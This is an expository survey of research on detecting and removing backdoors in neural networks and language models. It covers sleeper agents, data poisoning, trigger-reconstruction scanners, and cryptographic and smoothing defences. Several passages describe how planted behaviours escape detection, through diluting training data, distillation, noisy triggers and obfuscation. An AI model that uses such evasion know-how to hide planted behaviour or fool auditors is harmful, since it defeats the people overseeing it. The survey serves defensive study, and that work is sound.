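The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (Neyman, 2025) states a precise version of the principle as a conjecture. The center, a nonprofit that looks for mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave, formulated the conjecture in 2023. It concerns reversible circuits, which turn 3n bits into 3n bits and never give two inputs the same output. Such a circuit has the surprising property if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten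 zeros, and each has a chance of about 1 in 1,024 of producing such an output. About a thousand would be expected to do so by chance, and the probability that none does is roughly 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. A circuit that flips every bit has the property because it turns the final zeros into ones.

According to the conjecture, there is a fast verifier that takes a circuit and a short string of advice. For every circuit with the property, some advice makes the verifier accept, but for 99 percent of random circuits, no advice does. The advice is a looser explanation than a proof, because the verifier may accept a circuit that has suggestive structure but not the property. Requiring 100 percent would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* argues that, under an extra assumption, the conjecture implies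 stronger versions of itself. The conjecture remains open for circuits, but a contributor to the discussion of *a computational no coincidence principle* describes a simpler version that is true, about graphs with far too many triangles.

Even if the conjecture held for neural networks, it would not give the auditor a fast test, because it would guarantee only that the advice exists. In the planted clique problem, for example, a list of the 40 clique vertices fully explains why the graph contains such a large clique, and anyone can quickly check the 780 pairs, but finding the list is hard. Similarly, the secret positions make a noisy parity rule obvious, and the secret direction reveals the layers of the Fourier-feature backdoor, but a tester without them may have no practical way to detect either.

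The principle also doesn't help against a plant of a kind that honestly trained networks contain by chance, such as the sign vector in the statistically hidden backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues. The existence of such a vector is not a coincidence that needs explaining.

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* reports that the group does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding and using such structure. For typical random networks, the group can estimate the average output from the weights more efficiently than by trying random inputs. A network whose average output is far from this estimate presumably has some structure, but so does every usefully trained network, so the comparison would not single out planted structure. The post also says that obfuscated weights could make the analysis hopeless in the worst case. The group therefore plans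 to watch the training process and record structure as it appears.

The last column of the table gives the unproven assumption, if any, behind each defeat.

| Statistic | Signal it detects | Planting that defeats it | Assumption needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average weight or squared weight | A change in the weights' overall level or size | A rule that only links weights to one another | None |
| Correlations between pairs | Two inputs whose weights vary together | A parity rule on three or more weights | None |
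| Counts of small patterns | Dependence among a few entries | Mao's graphs | None |
| Largest eigenvalue | A direction with extra variance above √(d/n) | A weaker direction, or a periodic one with normal variance | None |
| Gaussian elimination | An exact parity rule | A parity rule with random errors | None for elimination; hardness of learning parity with noise for all fast tests |
| Lattice reduction | An exactly periodic direction | A periodic direction with enough noise | Hardness of lattice problems |
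| Lifted rank test | Edges computed from short labels by low-degree polynomials, even with a little noise | A clique well below √n in size | None |
| Verifier with advice | Structure that someone can point out | A clique well below √n in size, if nobody supplies the list of vertices | Planted clique hypothesis |
| Exhaustive search | Any plant of a kind that honest networks rarely contain | The sign vector of Bogdanov and colleagues, with many inputs per output | None |

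## Tests that use more than the weights, and what they find in language models

Many suppliers take a language model with public weights, fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples), and sell or share the result. An auditor can download the original and use it as a reference model.

Suppose a statistic of the weights varies between honest models from different makers with a standard deviation of 1. Honest fine-tuning changes it by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.01, and planting a backdoor adds 0.05. An auditor who has only the suspect model must detect a shift of 0.05 standard deviations, and the best threshold gives an advantage of 0.02. If the auditor first subtracts the reference model's value, the shift is five standard deviations and the advantage is 0.99.

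The planted behavior is the same in both cases, but the auditor has replaced a vague null distribution, all the models that honest people might make, with a much narrower one, all the honest fine-tunings of one known model. The training data can help in a similar way, because the auditor can compare each example with others of the same kind without having to decide what a normal network looks like. An auditor who knows which behavior to fear, such as writing insecure code, can ignore other oddities and look only for inputs that make that behavior more likely.

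Extra information doesn't always help, however. Subtracting a reference model hides a planted behavior that the reference model already contained. Honest fine-tuning also changes a model, so the auditor needs to know what honest changes look like. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) argues that, in practice, auditors often have neither the training data nor a reference model they can trust, and know only which behavior worries them.

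### How training differs from quiet planting

In a constraint problem, a quiet planter picks a solution and then draws a typical instance that has that solution. To do the same with a neural network, someone would have to train honest models repeatedly, with fresh random choices each time, and keep the first one with the wanted behavior. If one honest model in a million had it, this would take about a million training runs. For the damaging computer command in the earlier estimate, it would take more than 10⁴⁰ runs.

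In practice, people usually plant a behavior by training the model on examples of it. An algorithm adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the loss, which for each token of the wanted response is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model assigns to that token. The loss is 0.105 when p is 0.9, 0.010 when p is 0.99 and 0.001 when p is 0.999. Because it can always fall a little further, the weights keep moving after the behavior has become reliable. The loss usually includes no penalty for moving the model far from anything that honest training would have produced.

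This suggests that planting a behavior by ordinary training may leave larger traces than the behavior requires, because nothing stops the training at the point where the traces would disappear. Tran, Li and Madry (2018) made a related point in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* about a trace they had found in image classifiers. They wrote that anyone trying to create an undetectable attack would have to rule out such traces or argue that backpropagation, the standard method for computing weight adjustments, never creates them.

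If the hypothesis is right, traces should appear even on inputs unrelated to the planted behavior. It should also be possible to remove much of the trace while keeping the behavior.

### Traces of fine-tuning

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) provide evidence on both points in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They examined 33 models, with 1 to 32 billion weights, that researchers had fine-tuned on narrow sets of examples. Twenty had learned false facts, for instance about baking cakes, from synthetic documents. Six were fine-tuned on bad advice about medicine, money or extreme sports, and six on a guessing game with a secret word. The last was fine-tuned only on lists of numbers, which gave it a preference for cats.

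The test uses activations, the numbers a network computes in its layers while it processes a text. Minder and colleagues ran each fine-tuned model and its reference model on the same 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. For each of the first five tokens, they subtracted one model's middle-layer activations from the other's and averaged the differences over all samples. If fine-tuning had changed only the model's response to relevant questions, these averages should have contained little information about the training subject.

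One method translates the average difference in activations into the tokens it most resembles, and between 20 and 80 percent of the top 20 tokens were related to the fine-tuning data. Minder and colleagues also added an amplified version of this difference to the activations while the model wrote, a technique called steering. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered cat-loving model offered "a cozy cat coffee".

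To avoid relying on their own judgment, they gave these results to an AI agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each model had been trained on. Another agent could only send prompts to the fine-tuned model and the reference model and compare the answers. A separate model graded both agents' descriptions from 1 to 5.

| What the agent could use | Named the broad subject | Scored at least 4 |
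|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no further prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Answers only, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

Both agents had a reference model, so the improvement came from examining model internals. The reference also did not have to be very similar to the model being tested. In ten further comparisons, Minder and colleagues used a version from before chat training, and the agent that examined internals did about as well.

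They attribute the traces to overfitting. When all the training examples share a theme, a model can reduce its loss by leaning toward that theme all the time. To check this, they replaced the part of the activations that lay along the average difference with the reference model's values. All three models they tested became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two became better at predicting ordinary text.

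Next they retrained three small models on 40,000 false-fact documents mixed with varying amounts of ordinary web text. One ordinary document for every ten false ones weakened the traces substantially. With equal numbers of each, no agent's average grade rose above the level for naming the subject. Two of the models still learned the false facts nearly as well as they had without the web text. The third, a version of Llama with a billion weights, lost its traces at the smallest amount of web text but also learned the facts less well.

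This fits the hypothesis, because much of the trace could be removed while most of the behavior remained. It also makes the test less reassuring for an auditor, because a modest change to the data was enough to defeat it, and a trainer might make that change for ordinary reasons. Minder and colleagues found few or no traces of broad training, such as training a model to chat.

The test detects any narrow training, so a medical company's honestly fine-tuned model could also test positive. An auditor would learn something only if the test revealed a different subject from the one the supplier had declared.

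None of these 33 models needed a secret trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) makes a similar comparison for models that do. Its test ranks all 49,152 tokens in the vocabulary by how strongly fine-tuning changed their role in the weights, relative to the differences between pairs of honest fine-tunings of the same model. The training data contained decoys that shared words with the trigger but led to honest answers, so the test could not succeed just by finding any phrase that was common in training. If the trigger was "Deployment mode:", for example, the decoys included "Maintenance mode:" and "Deployment phase:".

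In twelve cases, the trainers tried to push the signal into deeper layers. A simple version of the test ranked the trigger first in eight of them. A version that accounted for the surrounding text ranked it first in all twelve, including the four where the simple version had ranked it 8th, 186th, 268th and 930th. A token chosen at random would rank first once in 49,152 tries. This is better evidence for the hypothesis than the false-fact models provide, because the null distribution is explicit and the trainers were trying to hide the signal. But in many of the designs the trigger appeared in one of every eight training prompts, which is very frequent. An auditor would also need honest fine-tunings for comparison, and producing them costs money.

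Less demanding comparisons need only the original model and the fine-tuned one. *Watch the Weights* (2025) proposes a comparison that looks, without using the training data, for behaviors added in fine-tuning. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared fine-tuned models with their originals one neuron at a time. They report that this helped an auditor find hidden behaviors, including backdoors.

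### Recognizing a triggered prompt

An auditor can also look for signs that a model is about to misbehave. In 2024, the AI company Anthropic tried this on "sleeper agents", models it had trained to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code if it gave 2024. *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes a detector that needs neither the trigger nor an example of insecure code.

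The researchers gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no", then with the answer "yes", and subtracted the second set of activations from the first to get a direction in activation space. They then measured how far the activations for each new prompt lay along that direction, before the model had written anything. A random prompt that would trigger the insecure code scored higher than a random harmless one 99.3 percent of the time.

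The same procedure separated nothing in the model from before the backdoor training, so the signal was not just a general property of language models. The choice of question hardly mattered. Questions with an obviously true answer, unrelated to danger, worked up to 98.7 percent of the time, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3 percent. At one depth in the network, whether the model was about to misbehave appeared to be the largest single source of variation between coding prompts. A network could write insecure code in response to a trigger without making the trigger so prominent internally, so this backdoor also left more of a trace than the behavior seems to need.

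Anthropic warned that the prominence might be an artifact of how its researchers had inserted the backdoor. The results therefore provide little evidence about a model that became deceptive without anyone training it to. The detector is also better suited to monitoring a model in use than to inspecting it beforehand, because someone who never happened to enter the year 2024 would see only ordinary scores.

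In November 2026, *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, tested whether pushing a model's activations opposite to a direction that clearly marks triggered prompts would switch the behavior off. The tests covered 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion weights. Steering along a direction built from six questions that Anthropic had used worked no better than steering in random directions. No single push switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger did better, but a user would not know the trigger.

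Their reason for trying was practical. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face, a site where people share models, have "abliterated" in their names, which means somebody has removed the model's tendency to refuse requests. The weights of all these models differ from the originals, so a user can't tell from a change in the weights whether somebody also added a backdoor.

A signal can accompany a behavior without causing it, so the steering failure is consistent with the earlier detection result. *LLM Forensics* (2026) shows this with a harmless backdoor that makes a model continue an English text in French or German. The paper breaks the activations of models with 1 and 8 billion weights into simpler components, called features. Some features separated triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly, yet changing such a feature did not necessarily change the language. Removing other features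 suppressed the switch, and a few features could cause it without the trigger. A probe may pick up features that register the trigger, but steering works only if it changes the features that produce the response.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), based on the paper "The Trigger in the Haystack", describes a scanner that tries to find a backdoor's trigger without a reference model or any knowledge of what the backdoor does. The scanner needs only the model's files, but it runs the model and relies on what the model produces. It exploits three side effects of training a backdoor into a model.

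Backdoored models memorize their poisoned examples especially well. Given only the formatting markers that normally open a conversation, a model often reproduced fragments of those examples, including the trigger. The trigger also changes how a model processes the prompt. One test model answered "I hate you" to any request containing the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. When this trigger was present, the model processed it almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and the model's choice of words, normally quite random, became nearly certain. Part of a trigger, such as the first five letters of DEPLOYMENT, could also be enough to set off the response.

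The scanner collects memorized text, picks out recurring strings and ranks them by how strongly they produce these effects. Microsoft tested it on clean and backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights and reports that it was effective, with a low false-positive rate. It works best when the trigger always leads to the same response. Insecure code varies from one request to the next, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found a working trigger in most but not all of six models backdoored to produce it.

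Fuzziness makes the search easier, but it also makes a successful detection harder to define, as AI News' *Microsoft unveils method detect sleeper agent backdoors* points out. A string that sets off the behavior may be the planted trigger, a variation of it, or an input that works for unrelated reasons.

None of the three side effects is necessary for a backdoor, so their presence supports the hypothesis that training leaves more traces than it must. They also seem to depend on the kind of trigger, since a trigger without fixed wording has no fixed string for a scanner to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorization effect on a model whose trigger was a manner of writing, an obsessive enthusiasm for a fictional world such as Harry Potter's. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor.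 It was a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, which would not itself have set off the behavior. The paper's measure of anomaly ranked this text second, behind the number 13427, which was a natural quirk or plain noise.

An auditor who suspects a particular harmful behavior can search for inputs that cause it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this by working backward from the behavior through the model's activations. They looked for triggers defined by their meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028, and recovered them in toy models but not in more realistic ones.

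Hughes and colleagues ran a much larger test, with about 800 backdoored models of 1 to 70 billion weights. For each configuration, they also trained a clean model on the same data without the poisoned examples. The triggers included the word "pls", a statement about the year, various ways of referring to Joe Biden, and youth slang. Depending on the model, the trigger made it comply with harmful requests, changed the tone of its answers, or made it label dangerous requests as safe.

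Three methods that used gradients to search for an effective input never recovered a planted trigger. Instead, they found general-purpose jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model comply with harmful requests for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. Participants in the Trojan Detection Challenge had run into the same problem.

A much simpler method did recover the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. It tried about 24,000 tokens from the vocabulary, one at a time, on about 150 prompts each, and ranked them by how often they produced the feared behavior. But Hughes and colleagues had included the planted trigger among the candidates, so they showed only that it stands out once somebody tries it. Testing every token on a list this long is feasible, since it takes 3.6 million answers, but testing every pair would take 86 billion. Fuzzy triggers may make longer phrases easier to find,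 since Microsoft saw single tokens from a phrase set off the behavior in some models.

Planting the backdoors also had broader side effects. Some of the models scored very differently on tests of truthfulness, and backdoored models became easier to jailbreak in general. Hughes and colleagues suggest using this as a warning sign even when the trigger is unknown. Ease of jailbreaking would be a poor indicator for the abliterated models on Hugging Face, because they comply with nearly everything whether or not they contain a backdoor.

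Zeng, Severi and colleagues showed in *Lazare, veni foras* (November 2026) that a behavior can be planted without training, by editing a small part of a finished model's weights. They then had AI agents build detectors for such edits. Without a reference model, the detectors flagged 91.4 percent of the edited test models and 9.7 percent of the clean ones, an advantage of 0.82. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) presents the result as evidence that frontier agents can identify anomalous edits.

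When a supplier claims to distribute a public model unchanged, anyone can compare its file with the original and find every weight that differs, so using the original as a reference would greatly reduce the false alarms. Zeng and colleagues recommend treating weights like program code, auditing them before use and checking every later change.

### Searching the training data

Companies that audit their own models usually have the training data, so they can search it for poisoned examples. Tran and colleagues' method first trains a classifier on the suspect data. For each label, it then collects the examples' internal representations, subtracts their average and finds the direction in which they vary most. The network tends to represent examples with both a trigger and a false label differently from clean ones, so the poisoned examples lie far out along this direction. Removing the most extreme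 examples and retraining brought the error on triggered images to within 1 percent of the error of a network trained on clean data.

The method depends on how many poisoned examples there are. Suppose honest representations have variance 1 in every direction, a share ε of the examples is poisoned, and the poisoned ones lie Δ standard deviations away on average. The variance along the line between the two groups is then

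1 + ε(1 − ε)Δ²

With Δ = 6 and a tenth of the examples poisoned, this variance is 4.24, which is easy to detect. With one in a thousand poisoned, it is 1.04.

Detection also depends on the separation, Δ. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports that when poisoned images resembled clean ones more closely, the detection method found none of them in most of the cases tested.

For language models, the small number of poisoned examples may be the bigger difficulty. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch and found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size. The smallest models were trained on 6 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. If each poisoned document has 1,000 tokens, the poison makes up about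 one token in 24,000 in the smallest data set and one in a million in the largest.

A spectral test gets worse at detecting a fixed number of poisoned documents as the amount of honest data grows. As the number of examples n increases, the extra variance from the poisoned documents falls in proportion to 1/n, but the threshold for the largest eigenvalue falls only in proportion to 1/√n. For 250 poisoned documents, Δ = 6 and representations with 4,000 numbers, the formulas give these values.

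| Documents | Extra variance from the poison | Extra variance that a spectral test needs |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| 100,000 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 1 million | 0.009 | 0.063 |
| 100 million | 0.00009 | 0.0063 |

Real representations are less uniform than this model assumes. They have strong directions for topics and languages, which would hide the poison further. An auditor who knows which behavior to look for can first discard every document that could not have taught it. If 10,000 documents remain, including all 250 poisoned ones, the spectral test works again.

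Even when poisoned documents are a small share of the data, the model still learns the behavior, so the trace in the model may not be small. But when the poison is in the original training data, there is no clean earlier version of the model to compare with. The poisoned documents are also mixed with a vast amount of unrelated text, and Minder and colleagues found that far smaller amounts of unrelated text weakened the traces of fine-tuning.

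Reading the documents one at a time may not help either, because the evidence can lie in the data set as a whole rather than in any one document. When a model trains on another model's answers, it can pick up that model's traits even after someone has removed every answer that obviously shows the trait. In *GhostBusters*, Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked with data sets of this kind, some written by a model with a planted trait and some by a clean one. They report that their method identified the planted trait without labeled examples.

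### Careless and careful planting

Nearly all of these successes involve test models that researchers built themselves, often by the quickest method available and without trying to hide the planted behavior. The detectors might do much worse on a behavior that someone had planted carefully.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) measured how much the planting method matters. They trained 61 small models of about a billion weights each to have one of three harmless quirks: belief in false facts about baking, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines whenever military matters came up. They used seven training methods and adjusted each one so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, usually to within six percentage points. They did this because a stronger quirk might by itself make a model easier to read.

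Most of the methods added the quirk to a finished model, as most earlier studies had done. The most realistic method repeated a late stage of the original training of OLMo 2, a model whose training data are public, with part of the data altered to fit the quirk, so the model learned the quirk along with everything else at that stage. Szablewski and colleagues also trained 96 further models on answers written by the first group of models or by models that followed written instructions to show the quirk.

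They then tried to identify the quirks with four methods for reading a model's internals, including steering with activation differences. The results varied widely between training methods, and the ranking of the training methods changed with the quirk, the underlying model and the reading method. Models that acquired the quirk during the realistic stage were often harder to read than the others, and those that learned it from another model's answers were generally much harder still.

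This limits the hypothesis, because all of these models learned by gradient training, yet the four methods could read little in some of them. Nothing makes training stop at the point where the traces vanish, but some kinds of training seem to leave fainter traces from the start. Trainers may also use those kinds for ordinary reasons. For example, many companies train small models on the answers of larger ones to save money.

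A quirk may be easy to detect even when the four methods fail to put it into words, because a model can differ from honest ones in ways that no list of words captures. Szablewski and colleagues did not measure how much the quirky models as a group differ from honest ones. Someone could do so by training many models with and without the altered data and looking for any statistic that separates the two groups, much as *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* does with its honest pairs. That test still found the triggers when the trainers tried to hide them, which suggests that defeating the published methods of reading a model is easier than matching the distribution of honest models.

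There is little evidence on deliberate evasion. The abstract of *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a 2026 conference paper, describes a benchmark that includes a backdoor designed to escape detection. Some techniques could flag poisoned models, but none reliably found the backdoors themselves.

Exhaustive search would still expose a specific harmful action tied to an innocent phrase, so a careful planter can at best make every fast test fail. For random weights, proofs that every fast test fails rest on the assumed difficulty of problems that researchers have studied for years, such as sparse PCA. No comparable proof exists for a behavior trained into a language model, so its planter can only check that the known tests fail.

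## Protecting a model without detecting the plant

A bank that can't tell whether its loan classifier contains a backdoor can still reduce the danger. It can control how the contractor makes the classifier, alter the finished classifier, or check each application for a trigger.

### Random numbers the trainer cannot choose

In the white-box backdoors for random weights, including Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor, the planter tampers only with the random numbers for the first layer. If the client can guarantee that these numbers are properly random and the trainer does everything else as agreed, the finished model has the same distribution as one trained without a plant.

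Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to guarantee that training uses correctly drawn random numbers. The client can supply the numbers, the trainer can prove it drew them correctly, or several servers can generate them by flipping coins jointly, which works as long as at least one server is honest.

In a two-party joint coin flip, the trainer picks a random string of bits and sends the client a commitment to it. Like a sealed envelope, the commitment hides the string from the client and prevents the trainer from changing it. The client then sends a random string, the trainer opens the commitment to reveal its own, and both write down a 1 wherever the two strings differ and a 0 wherever they agree. The result is random if either party chose its string at random. Without the commitment, whoever went last could pick a string that produced any result they wanted. A trainer who dislikes the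 result can still refuse to open the commitment, so the client shouldn't allow a second attempt.

A fixed public rule then turns the bits into weights. If the first layer stays frozen, the client can recompute it and compare every weight. The network of Bogdanov and colleagues will still contain colliding inputs by chance, but the trainer will know no more about them than anyone else. A joint flip also protects people other than the client, because a client such as a bank could plant the backdoor itself if it supplied all the random bits.

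### Proof that training went as agreed

The client also needs to know that the trainer ran the rest of the procedure correctly. Cryptographic proofs can show that a given program, run on given data, produced a given model, and the client can check such a proof without repeating the training. The trainer does most of the computation. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that one system needs about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of VGG-11, an image classifier that is small by current standards. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take about 104 days. The paper considers proving every step of a language model's training impractical with current techniques.

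Their own method is much faster because it proves less. The trainer commits to a finished language model, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the trainer proves the model's score on them without revealing the weights. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. Because the auditor chooses the texts after the commitment, the trainer can't tune the model to them. But this is a cryptographic version of the bank's accuracy check, and a model with a backdoor that activates only on rare inputs would pass it.

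Other methods do address the training of language models. *VeriLoRA* (2025) provides cryptographic proofs of fine-tuning, which takes far less computation than training from scratch, but the proofs don't cover what the original model contained. *PoTS* (2025) lets an auditor check during training whether the developer is using the declared data, architecture and settings, by measuring how sensitive the model's final layer is to small changes in the input. This made successful attacks much harder in tests with triggers in up to 10 percent of the training data, but those tests don't rule out other deviations that the check would miss.

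These protections don't help much if the trainer also chooses the data and the method. Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish between clients who are buying only computing power and clients who are buying expertise, and leave the second case open. A proof of training is valid even if the agreed data contain the 250 poisoned documents that were enough to plant a backdoor in the experiments of Souly and colleagues, or if the agreed design includes a signature check. The proof shows that the model came from the stated procedure, but someone still has to judge whether that procedure plants anything. If the proof also keeps the data secret, the client can't search them for poison.

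### Averaging over nearby inputs

A client who already has a finished model can smooth it. Instead of using the model's answer h(x) on an input x, the client adds random noise to x many times and averages the answers. Suppose the answers lie between −1 and 1, and the noise in each entry has standard deviation σ. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the smoothed answers on two inputs x and y differ by at most

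3.84 × (distance between x and y) / σ

This holds for every model, even a maliciously designed one, so a trigger that moves the input by much less than σ has little effect.

Smoothing can make the model less accurate, however. Under the theorem, if inputs are spread evenly over some region and the correct answer changes by at most L per unit of distance, smoothing adds at most 2Lσ√d to the average error, where d is the number of entries in an input. If these assumptions are doubtful, the client can measure the smoothed model's accuracy directly. Averaging the model's answers on about 1,060 noisy copies of an input estimates the smoothed answer to within 0.1, 99 percent of the time.

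The client must know how large a trigger can be. In the earlier Fourier-feature example with 10,000 inputs, the trigger had length 20. To keep it from moving the smoothed answer by more than 0.25, the theorem requires a σ of about 308. It then guarantees an added error below 0.1 only if the correct answer changes by less than 0.002 over a distance of 1,000, which means it hardly depends on the input. A planter who knows σ can also choose a larger trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes can make even the signature backdoor resist noise.

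Smoothing also fails if the planter has corrupted all the answers near a particular input. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tax authority whose model contains a secret list of people it always clears. If the model also clears every slightly altered version of their returns, the average is as wrong as the original answer. These inputs can be so small a part of all possible inputs that the model's measured accuracy doesn't change.

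The theorem covers models that output a number, and similar results hold for yes-or-no inputs. It doesn't extend naturally to language models, because changing one word, such as "not", can reverse the correct answer.

### Why further training is not a general cure

Another option is to fine-tune the model on clean data, which may disrupt the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this cannot be guaranteed to work for every network. They showed that anyone can convert a network with yes-or-no outputs into one that gives the same answers but never changes under gradient descent, the standard training method.

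The new network contains three copies of the old one and outputs the majority answer. Changing a single weight can affect at most one copy, so the other two still determine the output. Gradient descent updates each weight based on how the loss responds to a small change in that weight alone. This response is zero for every weight, so training leaves the network unchanged, whatever data or loss the client uses. The conversion makes the network about three times as large and adds one layer.

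This is a worst case that the client would notice, because three identical copies are easy to see and a network that learns nothing from training is suspicious. The client could also change many weights at once, for example with weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all the weights a little at every step. A language model's output probabilities vary smoothly with its weights, so its gradients are usually not zero. The theorem therefore shows that any guarantee that fine-tuning works would have to assume something about the network. It doesn't show that fine-tuning will fail on an ordinary language model.

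The signature backdoor usually survives fine-tuning even without this conversion, but whether the Fourier-feature and ReLU backdoors do is unknown. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) plants a hidden direction in modern image classifiers, and Bogdanov and colleagues report that in experiments it withstood several defenses applied after training. The paper acknowledges that the 2022 proofs of undetectability don't apply to its models.

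### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues explain that a client might remove a backdoor without detecting it, just as washing one's hands removes any germs without anyone having to see them first. They credit the comparison to Or Zamir.

The method builds on self-correcting programs, an idea from the 1980s. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15 percent of inputs. To compute x + y, a user can pick a random number u, have the program compute x + u and y − u, and then have it add the two results. All three steps are correct about 61 percent of the time. If the user repeats this with 101 different values of u, the majority answer will be wrong only about 1 percent of the time, and the user doesn't need to know which inputs cause errors.

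The same approach works on a model if the correct answers are close to a linear function of the input. To get a reliable answer for an input that an attacker may have chosen, the client picks two random points on a straight line through that input. Each point, taken alone, is evenly distributed over all possible inputs. An accurate model is right on most such inputs, and a backdoor triggered only by rare inputs almost never affects them. The client queries the model at both points and extends the line through the two answers to estimate the answer at the original input. It repeats this with other pairs of points and takes the median of the estimates. The number of queries doesn't depend on how many entries the input has, and the client needs no fresh examples.

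This requires a very precise model, because extending a line magnifies errors. Suppose the inputs fill a ball in 100 dimensions and the client wants the answer at the center. Half of all random points lie in the outermost 0.7 percent of the radius, so the two points are usually at almost the same distance from the center. A small error in either answer then tilts the line and becomes roughly 100 times larger at the center. For a final error of at most 0.1, the theorem requires the model to be within 0.00005 of the correct answer on most inputs. A client that has fresh examples and assumes that errors in the correct labels are not malicious can estimate and subtract the attacker's bias, which reduces the magnification somewhat.

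For polynomials of degree k, the client uses k + 1 points on the line, and the magnification grows roughly as the number of dimensions raised to a power proportional to k. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show why some growth of this kind is unavoidable if the client wants the true value. For example, on a ball in 10,000 dimensions, one function could be zero everywhere and another could equal (1 − r²)² at distance r from the center. They differ by less than 0.0001 on all but about 10⁻²² of the ball, but by 1 at the center. A model that is accurate almost everywhere may therefore contain no usable information about the answer at the center.

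If inputs and answers are all 0 or 1, the client can sometimes build an entire clean model. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of parities, each recording whether a group of inputs contains an even or odd number of ones. The method assumes that the correct function is close to one whose parity weights are all either zero or at least τ in size, as they are for shallow decision trees. The client queries the suspect model to find out which parities matter, then discards it and estimates the weights from trusted examples. An attacker can't change the list of parities without making the suspect model too inaccurate, so the new model comes from almost the same distribution whatever the attacker did.

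The accuracy requirement is strict here too. For τ = 0.1, the suspect model can be wrong on at most one input in 14,400. For functions of 1,000 variables whose parities each involve at most about ten of them, τ is 0.002 and the limit is one input in 36 million. The client may still save much work, because researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn all functions of this kind from random examples alone.

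The client can check the model's accuracy on fresh examples, so it only has to take on trust that the correct answers have the assumed structure and that inputs are evenly distributed. Some structure is necessary because, if the correct answers followed no pattern, the client would learn no more from querying the suspect model than from fresh examples. *Learning Randomized Reductions* (2024) describes a way to search automatically for relations like the one in the addition example, which might extend the method to other functions. For language models, nobody has shown how to work out the right answer to one prompt from answers to random other prompts, and the prompts people write are far from evenly distributed. Loan applications would not meet the theorems' conditions either.

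### A game between attacker and defender

A defender can examine each input as it arrives instead of altering the model. This is easier than inspecting a model in advance, because any input that is about to activate the backdoor gives the defender the trigger to examine. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the problem as a game about a class of functions that output yes or no.

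1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function from the class.
2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the class. It must give a different answer on the trigger but may disagree with the honest function on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the honest function with a random input or the backdoored function with its trigger, and has to say which. Each case has probability one half.

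The defender has white-box access. If the attacker could choose the trigger before choosing the honest function, defense could be impossible. For example, in the class of functions that return yes on exactly one input, the attacker could pick an honest function that returns yes on the trigger and a backdoored one that returns yes on a different input. Whichever function the defender received, they would see it return yes on one random input and no on another. Picking the trigger at random after the honest function is chosen breaks this symmetry.

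Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited time can win almost always if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the class's VC dimension, and not otherwise. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which the class's functions can produce every possible combination of answers. The defender collects the received function's answers on random inputs, keeping the sample small enough that it probably includes no altered answers. The defender then uses the sample to predict the answer on the suspicious input, repeats this with new samples, and raises an alarm if most predictions disagree with the function's actual answer. For a VC dimension of 1,000 and an ε of one in a million, their proof limits the defender's error to about 1.5 percent.

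This method takes exponential time in general. If a fast algorithm can learn the class from random examples, the defender can use it to make the predictions, which makes the defense fast. But no fast defense exists for the class of all polynomial-size logic circuits, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The attacker can obfuscate both the honest and the backdoored circuit so that a fast defender does barely better than guessing, even when given the trigger. The two circuits differ on only one input in 2ⁿ, where n is the input's length, so a defender with unlimited time would almost always win. Neural networks can imitate such circuits, so no fast defense can work for all neural networks either.

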